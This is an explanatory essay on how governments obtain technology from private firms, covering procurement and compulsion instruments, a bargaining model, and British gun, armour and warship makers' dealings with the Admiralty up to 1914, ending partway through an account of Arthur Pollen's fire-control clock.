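# Private technology firms and the state: historical precedents from British gunmakers to AI companies

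## How a state obtains what a private firm holds

Governments have long relied on private firms for technology that they could not or did not make themselves. In Britain and the United States since 1859, this technology has included rifled guns, warships, explosives, plutonium plants, telephone networks, integrated circuits, satellite links and, most recently, AI models. The firms usually depend on the state too, for large and reliable orders, permission to operate and often public money. How they divide the benefit depends on each side's alternatives and on the state's legal powers.

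Much of this history depends on the difference between influence and control. A firm has influence when it can change the terms on which the state gets what it wants, such as the price, the delivery date, who owns a patent or how a product may be used. The state has control when it can decide the matter over the firm's objections. Both can exist at once. A government may have clear legal power to take over a factory and still pay well for the owner's cooperation, because it expects worse work without it. A firm may get nearly everything it asks for over many years, then learn in a war or a lawsuit that someone else makes the final decision.

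### The instruments

Ranked by how far each overrides the firm's own choice, the main instruments run from a contract that the firm may decline to the permanent transfer of the business:

| Instrument | How it works in law | What the firm keeps | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | A contract that either side may decline | Its property, its know-how and the right to refuse | Only what it signs away |
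| Research funding | A grant or contract pays for work in advance and divides the resulting rights | The trained staff, and often the patents | Some secrecy, and often exclusive rights as against the state |
| Profit limits | A statute or contract clause caps earnings, or auditors reclaim the excess later | The business and the order | Profit above the limit, and the privacy of its accounts |
| Part-ownership | The state acquires shares on agreed terms | Day-to-day management, in most cases | Part of future profits, and sometimes the last word on a sale or merger |
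| Regulation and consent decrees | An agency makes binding rules under a statute, or a court turns the settlement of a government lawsuit into an order (a consent decree) | Ownership and operation | Freedom over prices, lines of business or patents |
| Export controls | The law forbids certain foreign sales without a licence | The home market | Some or all foreign customers |
| Exclusion from public business | An official finding bars the firm or its products from government work | Private customers | The state's custom, and sometimes that of the state's other suppliers |
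| Priority order | A legal order puts a government contract ahead of the firm's other business | Ownership and payment | The choice of whom to serve first |
| Seizure | The state takes temporary possession of a plant, usually with compensation | Title, and normally the plant's eventual return | Management in the meantime |
| Nationalisation | A statute or purchase moves the firm or its assets into lasting state ownership | Compensation, where the law provides it | The business |

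How forceful a measure is, in this sense, does not determine how much it harms the firm. An export ban can ruin a company that depends on foreign orders, whereas a priority order at a fair price may do little more than annoy some of the firm's other customers. Many arrangements also combine methods. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, which repays the firm's costs and adds a fee agreed in advance, is both a purchase and a limit on profit. In a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, the state owns the factory and a private firm runs it under contract, so the firm supplies skill and has no plant to lose.

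At the mild end, the state often pays for capacity as well as goods. In *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee that American law allows the government to do this through loans and loan guarantees, purchase commitments, subsidies, and equipment it installs in privately owned factories. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of such support for refineries. The firm receives capital and keeps its plant, and the state has a supplier it might otherwise lack in an emergency.

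A state can buy part of a firm and gain little control over it. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel announced that the United States government would buy 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using money already due to Intel under two earlier programmes. The terms gave the government no seat on the board and no right to inside information, and required it to vote with the board on most matters. The government also received a warrant, a right to buy a further 5 percent at $20 a share, which it can exercise only if Intel ceases to own at least 51 percent of its foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies. The warrant gives Intel a financial reason to keep its majority stake in that business.

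A state can also hold a "golden share", which gives it a veto over named decisions however small its stake. Smitson (2026), in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, compared a new Pentagon stake in tungsten to a golden share. The figure of 34 comes from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes such holdings. The legal basis for some of these deals is unclear. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the administration had never publicly stated its authority for the Defense Department's investments. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) briefed Congress on possible government stakes in private AI firms.

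A priority order lets the state require a firm to fill its order first, without changing ownership. Levin explained that under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a company that the president finds capable of the work must accept such an order and fill it before others, subject to some exemptions in the regulations. The US health department used this power in April 2020 for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators.

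American courts have seldom ruled on compulsion, so how much further it could go is uncertain. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, treated the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of steel mills as nearly the only landmark. Ward, a Pentagon official who works on the industrial base, argued that newer rulings make lawsuits more likely because they require clear authorisation from Congress for government actions of great economic significance. Ward worried more about delay than defeat, since a state that wins in court after two years may get what it needed too late.

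### Where bargaining strength comes from

The state's means of compelling a firm are slow, costly or legally doubtful, so most dealings end in a bargain. Each side's bargaining strength depends first on its outside option, which is what it can fall back on if talks fail. The state may be able to turn to another supplier, a government arsenal or an older technology, or it may do without. Armed forces sometimes pay extra to maintain a second source, meaning another firm or a state factory that can make the same item.

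A firm's outside option is mostly its other customers. A shipyard that can sell battleships only to its own navy faces a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, and that buyer can push for lower prices and better terms. The shipyard is in a much stronger position if it can also sell to foreign navies. Export controls can therefore weaken a firm's bargaining position even when their official purpose is secrecy, because they can leave it with one customer instead of several. Ward wrote a fictional crisis, set in 2027, about this conflict. In it, the big American defence contractors fight an order to put new weapons for the Pentagon ahead of certain foreign sales, because foreign customers bring in about 40 percent of their revenue.

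Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explained that the more patient party in a negotiation gets the larger share, and that a party can act beforehand to make itself more patient. Margaret Thatcher's government did this before confronting the miners' union by having the Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal. War makes a government desperate for delivery, which helps the firm, but it also makes harsh legal powers easier to pass and to defend in public.

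Knowledge is harder for a state to seize than property. A state can take a firm's drawings, machines and finished stock, but it has much less control over skills that exist only in the firm's staff, who may resign, work slowly or do only what their instructions require. It can open a patent to every competitor through a compulsory licence, which legally obliges the owner to let others use the patent free or at a set price, but those competitors may still struggle to make the invention work.

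*Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), an Oxford thesis that drew on the histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, compared the resources of the state and private firms. Both have research money and some capacity to innovate, though Leung judged that the government's capacity was falling behind. Only the state can change the law. Public concern constrains both, because governments answer to citizens and firms need customers and employees. Leung also counted researchers as a third party, one that can often turn public concern to its advantage.

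Muthoo showed that a public commitment strengthens a negotiator's position if breaking it would do the negotiator serious harm. The tactic is risky, because if a minister and a chief executive have both publicly sworn never to concede the same point, they may be unable to reach a deal.

### A worked example

Suppose that a capability is worth 100 to the state and costs the firm 20 to supply. Working together creates 80 to share. If the talks fail, the state turns to its next-best choice, which is worth 40 to it after all costs, and the firm turns to other business that brings a profit of 10. Those fallbacks come to 50, so agreement adds 30. An equal split of that gain gives each side its fallback plus 15, which is 55 for the state and 25 for the firm. The price that produces both figures is 45. As a formula:

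price = ½ × (value to the state + firm's cost − state's fallback + firm's fallback)

The price falls by half of any increase in the state's fallback and rises by half of any increase in the firm's. A second supplier that raised the state's fallback from 40 to 60 would lower the price from 45 to 35. A foreign customer that raised the firm's fallback from 10 to 30 would instead increase the price to 55. If the two fallbacks together exceeded 80, the two sides would not make a deal, because no price would suit both.

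If the state can compel delivery at a price of 22, but unwilling work is worth only 70 to it, its fallback rises from 40 to 48 (70 minus 22). The firm's fallback drops from 10 to 2, because the order deprives it of the other business. Agreement still adds 30, and splitting that gain equally now gives a price of 37. The state pays 8 less without using the power. Half of that saving comes from its own better fallback and half from the firm's worse one.

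In this second case the state has control, because it can compel delivery even if the firm objects. The firm still has influence, however. It earns 17, rather than the 2 it would earn under compulsion, entirely because willing work is worth more than compelled work. If compelled work were also worth 100, the firm would have nothing of value to withhold, and the price would fall to 22.

The exact prices depend on how fallbacks affect the bargain, which is disputed. Muthoo gave an equal split of the gain as the likely result when the parties are equally patient and equally wary of risk, and when some outside event might end the talks at any moment. If the talks can end only when one party chooses to walk out, a fallback counts only if it beats what its owner would have got anyway, since otherwise the threat to use it is not credible. Under that rule, the parties first divide the full 80 equally,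 at a price of 60, and the state's original fallback of 40 gains it nothing.

| Situation | State's fallback | Firm's fallback | Price with an equal split of the gain | Price if only a better fallback counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No power to compel | 40 | 10 | 45 | 60 |
| Compelled work worth 70 | 48 | 2 | 37 | 52 |
| Compelled work worth 100 | 78 | 2 | 22 | 22 |

The direction is the same under both rules, but under the second, a weak power to compel may be of no use to a government. If compelled work were worth only 60, the state could get 38 by force, less than the 40 it already had, and the price would stay at 60.

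All these versions assume that the parties know every number, so they always reach a deal when one is available. Real negotiators have to estimate. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) models two parties who exchange offers and can at any point try to impose a settlement by legal, military or political force. Using force is costly, and each party knows only its own cost. At most one party can prefer force to the ordinary bargain, and the other makes it an offer based on an estimate of its cost. If the estimate is wrong, the talks collapse and one of them uses force. When both parties are indifferent to risk, a wider gap between the expected result of force and the terms that talks alone would produce either raises the chance of collapse or leaves it unchanged. By this reasoning, a state is most likely to use compulsion where the law would give it far more than it could get by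 negotiating.

The calculation also changes when the state and the firm expect to deal with each other again. The cost of 20 covers supply but not the earlier research. If that research cost the firm 10, a price of 22 leaves it with a loss of 8 and little reason to develop the next capability. Other firms that see this may avoid public work or charge more for the risk. Suppliers also have reason to protect their reputations, since a company that exploits an emergency risks a harsher law afterwards.

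The example also treats the state as a single actor. In practice, an army may want the weapon at once, a treasury may want it cheaply, and a competition authority may be suing the company the army wants to work with. Legislatures control the money, and courts can forbid the arrangement. A well-connected firm can get one office to protect it from another. Some disputes also leave no room for compromise, because a firm that objects to a particular use of its product may be unable to accept even a limited form of that use.

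To understand a case, a reader needs to know what the firm held, whether a patent, a plant, a skilled workforce or only a head start. The reader also needs to know who set the terms and by which instrument, what later changed them, such as a rival supplier, a new customer, a war or a statute, and who decided when the firm and the state wanted different things.

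## British gun and warship makers and the Admiralty, 1859–1914

Until the 1850s the British state made nearly all its heavy guns at Woolwich Arsenal, near London, and most of its warships in the Royal Dockyards. Private firms took on extra work in wartime and lost it when peace returned. *Battleships and Dividends* (Marchisio, 2012) attributes the end of this arrangement to the pace of invention. Guns and wooden warships had once served for decades, but from the late 1850s new guns and ships went out of date within a few years, and the state's works could not always keep up. By 1914 private firms held more than three-quarters of the navy's orders for guns and munitions. The Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy, also depended on a handful of them for armour and for the machinery that aimed its heaviest guns.

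### Armstrong's bargain with the Crown

William Armstrong, a Newcastle solicitor turned crane maker, designed a new gun after reading that British artillery had performed poorly in the Crimean War. It loaded from the rear instead of the muzzle, and grooves inside the barrel spun the shell to make it more accurate. Iron tubes shrunk around a steel core made the barrel light and strong. In 1858 the War Office, which ran the army and at that time also supplied the navy's guns, preferred it to a rival design by the Manchester engineer Joseph Whitworth. France was building an armoured warship that the best British naval gun could not pierce, so the government wanted the new weapon quickly.

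In 1859 Armstrong gave his gun patents to the Crown. In return he received a knighthood and a new post as Engineer for Rifled Ordnance at £2,000 a year, and he later ran the gun factory at Woolwich. His partners in the crane business set up the Elswick Ordnance Company in Newcastle. The government guaranteed up to £50,000 of their spending on it and signed a ten-year contract to buy its guns. The state now had two factories that could make Armstrong's design, but he was supervising the public one while his friends owned the other.

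Elswick grew quickly. Government payments to it rose from £31,551 in 1859–60 to £398,327 the following year, and totalled £1,113,417 between 1858 and 1865. Woolwich made about three-quarters of the 110-pounders, the navy's new standard gun, while Elswick made most of the 40-pounders and nearly all the trial pieces.

The government ended the contract in 1862, with more than half its term still to run. In January 1863 it paid Elswick £85,000 in compensation, and on 5 February Armstrong resigned his post. By 1862, relations with France had improved after the trade treaty of 1860. The breech of the 110-pounder sometimes broke or blew out when the gun fired. Critics disliked Armstrong's double position and said that Elswick charged too much. In 1862 Major William Palliser also patented a way to turn old cast-iron guns into rifled ones by fitting a wrought-iron tube inside them. Woolwich could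 do this cheaply with guns the state already owned, so the government had a much better fallback than it had in 1859.

The complaint about Elswick's prices looks weak. Elswick charged £500 for a 110-pounder and made a profit of £38. Its costs of £462 included £60 for depreciation and interest, which Woolwich left out of its figure of £425. Without those items Elswick's gun cost £402, slightly less than Woolwich's on these accounts. Somebody in the War Office leaked the comparison that was less flattering to Elswick. The two works may also have counted other costs differently.

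The state kept the patents to the breech-loading design, but in 1868 the War Office withdrew all its breech-loaders and went back to muzzle-loaders. Armstrong kept a modern gun factory, a trained workforce and a list of foreign customers from the crane trade. He merged the gun and crane businesses in 1863 and looked for buyers abroad. *Arms and the State* (Bastable, 2004) traces the firm's sales to both sides in the American Civil War and to Egypt, Turkey and Italy. Britain had forbidden its companies to supply either American army, but Armstrong got round the ban through legal loopholes and third parties. Turkey ordered guns and ammunition worth £150,000 in 1864, and Italy bought about £100,000 worth of guns in 1865–66. British orders over the firm's first fifteen years averaged only about £1,654 a year.

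Governments could have stopped this trade but chose not to. Ministers expected any naval war to be short and to be decided by the fleet that existed on the first day. Exports also gave work to factories that Britain might need later. An Act of 1900 allowed the government to forbid arms exports that might be used against British forces, but Marchisio found no sign that it used the power before 1914.

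The navy returned to Armstrong because Woolwich fell behind. In 1879 a muzzle-loading gun aboard HMS *Thunderer* exploded and killed eleven men after the crew accidentally loaded it twice, a mistake that was almost impossible with a breech-loader. The Admiralty leaned towards Armstrong's new breech-loading designs, but the War Office insisted on Woolwich, which had no final design for a 12-inch gun until February 1882, and several warships entered service without all their main guns. Armstrong's Elswick works supplied 18 of the 22 large guns for the next class of battleships. By then the firm had merged with a shipyard and could sell a foreign navy a complete armed warship under one contract. Between 1884 and 1895 only 36 percent of the payments it received came from the British army and navy.

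### Tenders, approved firms and the royal factories

Public alarm about the fleet in 1884 and 1888 led to large building programmes that the dockyards could not complete alone. Contracts for ships and engines rose from 8 percent of the naval budget in 1879–80 to 23 percent in 1897–98, not counting purchases of guns. New firms took up the work, including Vickers, a Sheffield steelmaker that had been selling gun forgings to Woolwich and Armstrong. Vickers doubled its capital in 1887 to equip itself to make guns and armour. In 1897 it bought a shipyard at Barrow and the Maxim Nordenfelt gun company, and became Armstrong's equal.

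To compete for gun orders, a firm first had to be on an official list of capable suppliers. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, in *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex*, describe how the War Office's Contracts Department then invited the listed firms to tender for both naval and army guns. Orders went to the firm offering the lowest acceptable price and the quickest delivery. The Admiralty had its own ordnance directorate from 1888 but began allocating its own contracts only after 1909.

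Removal from the list could ruin a company. In 1907 the War Office and the Admiralty struck off Cammell Laird, a maker of armour and ships, after the chief inspector at Woolwich questioned the quality of its products. The chairman told the Admiralty that a firm its own government did not trust had no hope of foreign contracts either. Cammell Laird paid no dividend in 1908 or 1909, and it got back on the list only after changing its management and reorganising its works. The state could therefore damage a supplier's chances of selling abroad by declining to buy from it, even without export controls.

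The Royal ordnance factories were the state's second source, and they had first call on its orders in quiet years. The naval orders for guns and munitions that Lloyd-Jones and Lewis took from War Office returns show how this worked:

| Year | Royal factories (£ million) | Private firms (£ million) | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1900 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 41.6% |
| 1901–02 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 54.1% |
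| 1907–08 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 40.0% |
| 1910–11 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 51.9% |
| 1913–14 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 77.6% |

Over the whole period the royal factories' naval work stayed between £1.1 million and £1.8 million a year, so nearly all the changes in naval spending fell on the private firms. The army's orders varied even more. Private firms received £11.6 million of them in 1900–01, during the South African War, and £1.6 million four years later. Trevor Dawson of Vickers complained that his firm had spent heavily on new plant during the war and then received practically no further government orders. Marchisio repeated an estimate that in 1909–14 the army placed 80 percent of its gun and shell orders with the royal factories, while the navy placed 80 percent of its own with private firms. The yearly returns suggest instead that private firms received about 55 percent of the army's orders and 65 percent of the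 navy's.

This is the best evidence for reading the state as a monopsonist that could starve its suppliers at will. It fits some products much better than others, because the state's own capacity was so uneven:

| Product | What the state could make itself | Private suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hulls | The dockyards built 17 of the 42 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers begun before the war | More than thirty large shipbuilders |
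| Guns | Woolwich made them throughout | Armstrong, then Vickers, later Coventry and Beardmore |
| Heavy gun mountings | Little or nothing by the 1900s | Armstrong and Vickers, with Coventry from 1909 |
| Armour | Nothing, after an unsuccessful trial plate in 1863 | Five firms by 1902 |
| Submarines | Almost nothing until 1911 | Vickers |

Dreadnoughts, which Britain introduced in 1905–06, were large, fast battleships armed almost entirely with heavy guns. Each needed several mountings, the armoured, hydraulically powered structures that turned, raised and loaded its guns. When the Admiralty cut spending after 1905, it reserved the building of new hulls for its own dockyards but still had to buy mountings from private works.

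The largest firms could also sell to foreign navies. British orders made up all of the warship work at Vickers's Barrow yard in 1903, 28 percent in 1907, and 90 percent in 1910, once the navy was buying again. Foreign warship orders worth more than £5 million replaced much of the lost work and weakened the Admiralty's leverage over the firm. Exports did not stop Armstrong from cutting more than 8,000 jobs between 1905 and 1908.

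### The search for a third gunmaker

The Admiralty knew it relied on too few firms for heavy guns and tried several times to develop another supplier, but Armstrong and Vickers each absorbed a candidate before it could do much for the navy. The first candidate was Whitworth's company, which still had a small gun business. In December 1896 Andrew Noble, who by then ran much of Armstrong's firm, complained that "our friends at the Admiralty" were fostering Whitworth at Armstrong's expense. Armstrong bought Whitworth the next month, partly to keep it from Vickers. Beardmore, a Glasgow steelmaker, then borrowed heavily to enter the armour and gun trades and ran out of credit. Vickers bought half of it in 1902, and Marchisio judged that Vickers mainly wanted to check a possible rival.

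Coventry Ordnance Works was harder to absorb. It was owned by three large companies, with John Brown holding half and Cammell Laird and the Fairfield shipyard a quarter each. These companies made armour or built warships, but the gun work went to Armstrong and Vickers. In 1905 they turned a small Coventry gun business into a plant meant to fully arm one battleship a year.

In 1906 the Admiralty wanted to place its gun contracts only with Armstrong and Vickers, two suppliers it had long known and trusted. The War Office's Contracts Department, which issued the tenders, replied that free competition should decide. It pointed out that Coventry could make small-calibre guns and was already making a good part of the army's new field artillery. The Admiralty would not give way, so the question went to the Treasury, which sided with the Contracts Department, reasoning that open tendering would cost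 less and make supplies safer in an emergency. It ruled that whenever the Admiralty went to private firms for guns of any calibre, it must invite Coventry to tender.

The ruling gave Coventry only the right to bid. The company received no Admiralty order for heavy mountings until 1909, and in January of that year its directors reported that the lack of one had held up a contract with the Italian government. Armstrong and Vickers also worked against it. A War Office report of 1910 recorded a suspicion that competitors had cut their prices on field guns to stifle Coventry, and the two firms lobbied to stop the government from showing it the designs they had submitted. Noble had already told the Admiralty in 1903 that royalties on a few patented details were poor compensation for helping rivals who had borne none of the expense. An inventor without a factory had even less protection, as Arthur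 Pollen later found with his gunnery instruments.

Marchisio wrote that the Admiralty favoured Coventry's growth, whereas Lloyd-Jones and Lewis showed that it defended the two older firms. Both can be right, but for different years. The Admiralty resisted Coventry in 1906, when its budget was shrinking, and gave it large orders after 1909, when it needed every gun shop in the country. Coventry's naval ordnance work in hand rose from £28,840 in August 1907 to £1,117,333 in January 1912.

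Coventry lost £54,600 in 1908 and £187,200 in 1911. A shortage of orders may explain the early losses but not the later ones, because the managing director reported in November 1910 that the works were almost fully occupied. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis blamed inefficient production. If the suspicion about cut prices was correct, the government gained from having Coventry as a second source whether or not the company made money, while shareholders in Sheffield and on the Clyde bore its losses.

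### Officers on the payroll and the scare of 1909

Firms hired officers for their expertise and contacts. The practice was as old as the private gun trade. Noble had been secretary of the official committee that compared Armstrong's guns with Whitworth's before he joined Armstrong in 1860. Dawson, a naval officer who had worked on experiments at Woolwich, joined Vickers in 1896. Rear Admiral Charles Ottley, a former head of naval intelligence, was secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main body for military planning, until 1912 and then joined Armstrong's board.

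The most striking case of an officer joining an arms firm was that of Reginald Bacon, who had helped to design HMS *Dreadnought* and had commanded her. From 1907 he was Director of Naval Ordnance, responsible for the navy's guns, and in 1909 he left to become managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works. Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, complained to the First Lord, its minister, that it was "very unpleasant our officers being seduced". At the end of November that year Charles Ellis, who represented the shipbuilder John Brown on Coventry's board, wrote that drawings for 12-inch gun mountings had been at the Admiralty with no sign of approval. He was sure that Bacon would take the matter up in person. Within a month the Admiralty had approved several of the drawings.

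Lloyd-Jones and Lewis based their argument on episodes like this. They used the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's idea of countervailing power, in which sellers who face a dominant buyer build up enough strength to hold it in check. They argued that directors with naval and political connections gave the arms firms this strength, and that by 1914 the Admiralty and a small group of contractors had formed a "naval industrial complex", a coalition with a shared interest in naval spending. They found no equivalent coalition for the army.

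Connections had limits, however. In November 1906 the Marquess of Graham, a director of Beardmore and former private secretary to a Chancellor of the Exchequer, wrote privately to the First Lord. He asked that the company be allowed to tender for the engines of new battleships as well as their hulls, citing the enormous sum it had spent on a new shipyard. The Admiralty agreed, but Beardmore won no firm contracts for engines or heavy naval guns until orders rose after 1909. Such connections could win a firm permission to tender or speed up a drawing, but they seem to have been much less help in winning orders when the navy had no money.

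The Mulliner affair raised the more serious possibility that a contractor could help create demand for its own products. Herbert Mulliner, who ran the Coventry works before Bacon, warned the government from 1906 that Krupp, the German arms firm, was enlarging its capacity to make heavy guns and mountings. If so, Germany could finish battleships faster than its published programme implied. Ministers paid little attention until the winter of 1908–09, when fear of German building took hold, and in March 1909 they heard Mulliner in person. Britain had laid down two capital ships (battleships or battlecruisers) under the previous year's estimates. It now began eight, six of them in private yards.

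Mulliner had an obvious commercial motive, since his heavy gun shops had no naval mountings to make. The alarm also proved mistaken. Marchisio described it as resting on a wrong assumption that Germany was speeding up its construction. But Mulliner was one of several informants, including the Admiralty's own attachés. The opposition was also campaigning for more ships, and most of the new work went to Coventry's competitors. Mulliner did not profit personally. Coventry's owners replaced him with Bacon in 1909, and he wrote to *The Times* to complain that the government had ignored his warnings for years. Coventry's naval ordnance work rose fivefold between November 1908 and January 1910, but the scare, the change of managing director and the increase in the naval budget all happened in those fourteen months, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

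### Shared patents and agreed prices

Critics at the time suspected that the competition was a sham. In pamphlets such as Philip Snowden's *Dreadnoughts and Dividends* (1914), radicals and socialists accused arms firms of forming an "armaments ring" to fix prices and divide up markets, and such a ring did exist among armour makers.

Around 1890 the American engineer H. A. Harvey found that heating a steel plate against charcoal for about three weeks and then quenching it gave it a much harder face. The leading British armour makers showed no interest until Harvey's agents threatened to set up their own armour company. John Brown, Cammell and Vickers then became the only shareholders in a new company that held the British rights. Armourers in France and elsewhere in Europe, with Krupp prominent among them, set up similar companies for their own markets. Whenever a member won an order for Harvey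 plate, it paid part of the profit to its company, which distributed the money as dividends to all the members, including those that had lost the contract.

When Krupp developed an even stronger plate in the mid-1890s, it sold the rights to these companies. In 1900 the three British firms formed Harvey United Steel to manage both sets of patents in Britain, and Armstrong joined the pool when it began to make armour. The pool lasted until the patents ran out in 1911. During most of the naval race, British and German armour makers therefore had a financial interest in the same inventions. Vickers also made a shell fuze under licence from Krupp, which led to an awkward claim for royalties after the war.

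This benefited the Royal Navy, which could buy plate made by the best German process from works in Sheffield. The disadvantages are harder to measure. A firm that shares in its rivals' profits loses less when one of them wins an order, so it has less reason to cut its price or develop a competing process. Marchisio thought that discouraging competing processes was part of the purpose. The state had no armour works of its own to compare costs with, so it was poorly placed to notice if it was paying too much.

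There is less evidence that firms agreed on gun prices in Britain. In April 1896 Armstrong's board decided to find out unofficially whether Armstrong and Whitworth could quote roughly the same price for battleship mountings, and Armstrong bought Whitworth some months later. From 1906 Armstrong and Vickers had a firm understanding about foreign orders. On Chilean warships, for example, whichever firm built the ship paid the other 12.5 percent of the value of the armaments. A confidential paper for Armstrong's board, probably from 1913, said that without such arrangements competition would reduce profits almost to nothing. Chilean taxpayers bore the cost of the agreement on their country's warships, while British taxpayers may even have gained, if it helped to keep British gun shops open between naval orders.

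In *The Business and Technology of the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1900-1930*, Corker (2016) treated collusion and collaboration as defences against an uncertain market. This is a reasonable explanation of the firms' motives, because government orders swung violently, but firms that colluded for this reason could still have overcharged the government.

### Profits and deliveries

Lloyd-Jones and Lewis concluded that contractors did not profiteer. Their own figures leave room for doubt, since between 1908 and 1913 net profits trebled at Vickers and doubled at Armstrong. Dividends, as a percentage of each company's share capital, varied widely. The averages here come from the yearly figures that Marchisio collected:

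| Firm | 1900 | 1908 | 1913 | Average, 1898–1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | 20 | 10 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Vickers | 20 | 10 | 12.5 | 13 |
| John Brown | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Cammell Laird | 17.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Beardmore (from 1902) | – | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Measured by dividends, the two firms that dominated heavy guns and mountings did best, and they had the most foreign business. Beardmore, which made many of the same things but lacked their reputation and export trade, did worst. Arms contracts evidently did not guarantee wealth. Dividends are a crude measure, however, because they do not show the profit on a particular contract, and companies with several works could move profits between them through the prices they charged internally. Historians disagree about how profitable warship building was. One found that the Fairfield yard earned much more on naval work than on merchant ships,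 while another found that the main naval shipbuilders' returns were not unusually high.

Submarines are the clearest case of high prices. Vickers acquired the British rights to an American design and from 1904 had a virtual monopoly of the Royal Navy's submarines. It made a profit of close to 50 percent on its costs, and about £1.25 million in total between 1902 and 1914. The state had no alternative supplier, and Vickers held the patents. By contrast, the dockyards and dozens of private yards could build hulls. Coventry's losses do not show that Armstrong's and Vickers's prices were fair, because a badly run newcomer can lose money at prices that are very profitable for an efficient firm. On the whole, the charge of collusion at public cost is plausible for armour and submarines, weaker for guns once Coventry could compete, and weakest for hulls.

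The firms delivered, but late. According to an Admiralty memorandum, British yards could build a dreadnought in about 27 months, compared with 36 in Germany. By 1914 Britain had received 21 new dreadnoughts and Germany 17. But Parliament had approved 35 since 1906, and Lloyd-Jones and Lewis put the share of orders delivered at 60 percent in Britain and 68 percent in Germany. Some of the undelivered ships had been ordered recently, but Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, complained of delays and congested yards. The government dockyards were partly to blame, and so was Vickers. A 1912 internal report on its Barrow yard found poor discipline and said that the progress of construction had been misrepresented. The concentration on naval work also left little capacity for army orders, and David Lloyd George later blamed this concentration for the shell shortage of the First World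 War.

Foreign orders had kept these firms in business when the navy was not buying, but now they took up space the navy needed. Rear Admiral Troubridge, chief of the Admiralty's war staff, warned in the summer of 1912 that the country could not make enough gun mountings for its naval programme. The yards would have to build for Britain alone, or Britain would have to acquire the ships they were building for other powers. It had already done so in 1863, when it seized two vessels ordered by the Confederate states, and in 1878, when it bought a Brazilian ironclad during a war scare. In August 1914 the government took over two battleships built for Turkey, one by Armstrong's and the other by Vickers.

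## Taking an invention and buying a company: Pollen and Anglo-Persian Oil, 1900–1925

Armstrong and Vickers could survive a quarrel with the Admiralty because it needed their factories as well as their designs. Arthur Pollen and the Anglo-Persian Oil Company had less to bargain with. Pollen had invented a new method of aiming naval guns, which the Admiralty studied for years before it fitted a rival system designed by one of its own officers. Anglo-Persian had the right to extract oil from a large part of Persia but too little money to do it, and in 1914 the British government bought a majority of its shares.

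### What Pollen's machine computed

Pollen managed the Linotype company, which made typesetting machines. In 1900 he watched a British warship at gunnery practice off Malta. Naval Gazing's *Rangekeeping Part 2* (2019), an article on a naval history blog, reports that the ships fired at no more than 1,500 yards, while in South Africa the same guns were firing on land at 8,000 yards or more. Officers told him they lacked a good enough rangefinder, but his engineers looked into it and found a harder problem.

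A shell takes many seconds to reach a distant ship, so the gunner has to aim at the place where the target will be. If the target is closing at 30 knots and the shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, the range falls by nearly 340 yards in the meantime. The gunner therefore needs to know how fast the range is changing, and also how fast the bearing, the direction of the target, is changing:

rate of change of range = relative speed × cos A

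rate of change of bearing = relative speed × sin A ÷ range

Here A is the angle between the line of sight and the target's motion relative to the firing ship. The two rates depend on each other, because A changes with the bearing and the range appears in the second formula. If two ships steam in opposite directions at 20 knots each and pass 5,000 yards apart, the range is falling by about 16 yards a second when the target is 45 degrees off the bow. Less than four minutes later, when the ships are abreast, the range stops falling and starts to rise, although neither ship has changed course or speed.

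The navy's instruments of 1906 worked well only when the range changed slowly and steadily. Pollen and Harold Isherwood, a Linotype designer, wanted a machine that would measure the range and bearing and automatically keep track of how fast each was changing. It needed a gyroscope to cancel the swing of the firing ship's bow, since an error of one degree moves the aim by 87 yards at a range of 5,000 yards. It also needed an integrator, a mechanism that adds up a changing rate to give the current range. In a common type, a small wheel rests on a spinning disc and turns faster the further it sits from the centre. The wheel tends to slip when moved across the disc to change the rate. Isherwood designed an integrator that could change its rate while running, and it became the core of the Argo Clock, one of the most advanced analogue computers of its day.

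Frederic Dreyer, a naval gunnery officer, found a simpler method. He plotted each measured range against time and read the rate of change from the slope of the line. An operator could spot wild readings by eye and ignore them. In about 1910 he combined this with a plot of bearings and the navy's existing instruments in one machine, the Dreyer Table. It was cheaper and relied more on the judgement of the officer using it.

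### Exclusivity and its end

The Admiralty had to study Pollen's system to judge it, and once it had done so, it needed him less. An ordinary patent would have revealed the design to foreign navies. Routledge, which publishes a volume of Pollen's papers, dates the Admiralty's cooperation with him from 1906. The Admiralty supported his development work in return for exclusive use of the system. The agreement kept the system from foreign navies but left Pollen with a single customer.

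The Admiralty's budget fell in 1907, and it dropped a plan to buy an early version of Pollen's clock for half the fleet. It did buy large numbers of his gyroscopically steadied rangefinder. According to Naval Gazing, Pollen promised results that still needed years of development and made enemies easily. In *Analog Superpowers*, a talk based on her book of the same name, Epstein (2025) added that the Admiralty feared "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier, as it had when it looked for a third gunmaker. But now it had an alternative inside the service, and by 1912 it had decided not to renew Pollen's exclusive agreement.

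In June 1913 an MP asked whether the Admiralty would adopt the Pollen system or stop other countries from acquiring it. Winston Churchill replied that the navy would rely on a more satisfactory system by its own experts, according to Hansard (1913), the official record of Parliament. He said Pollen could make public use of all the essential features of his own system but could not disclose any service secrets he had learned while working with the Admiralty, and that the Official Secrets Act applied to him. Another MP asked whether Churchill himself had invited the owners of the patent to negotiate. Churchill said his first answer largely covered the point.

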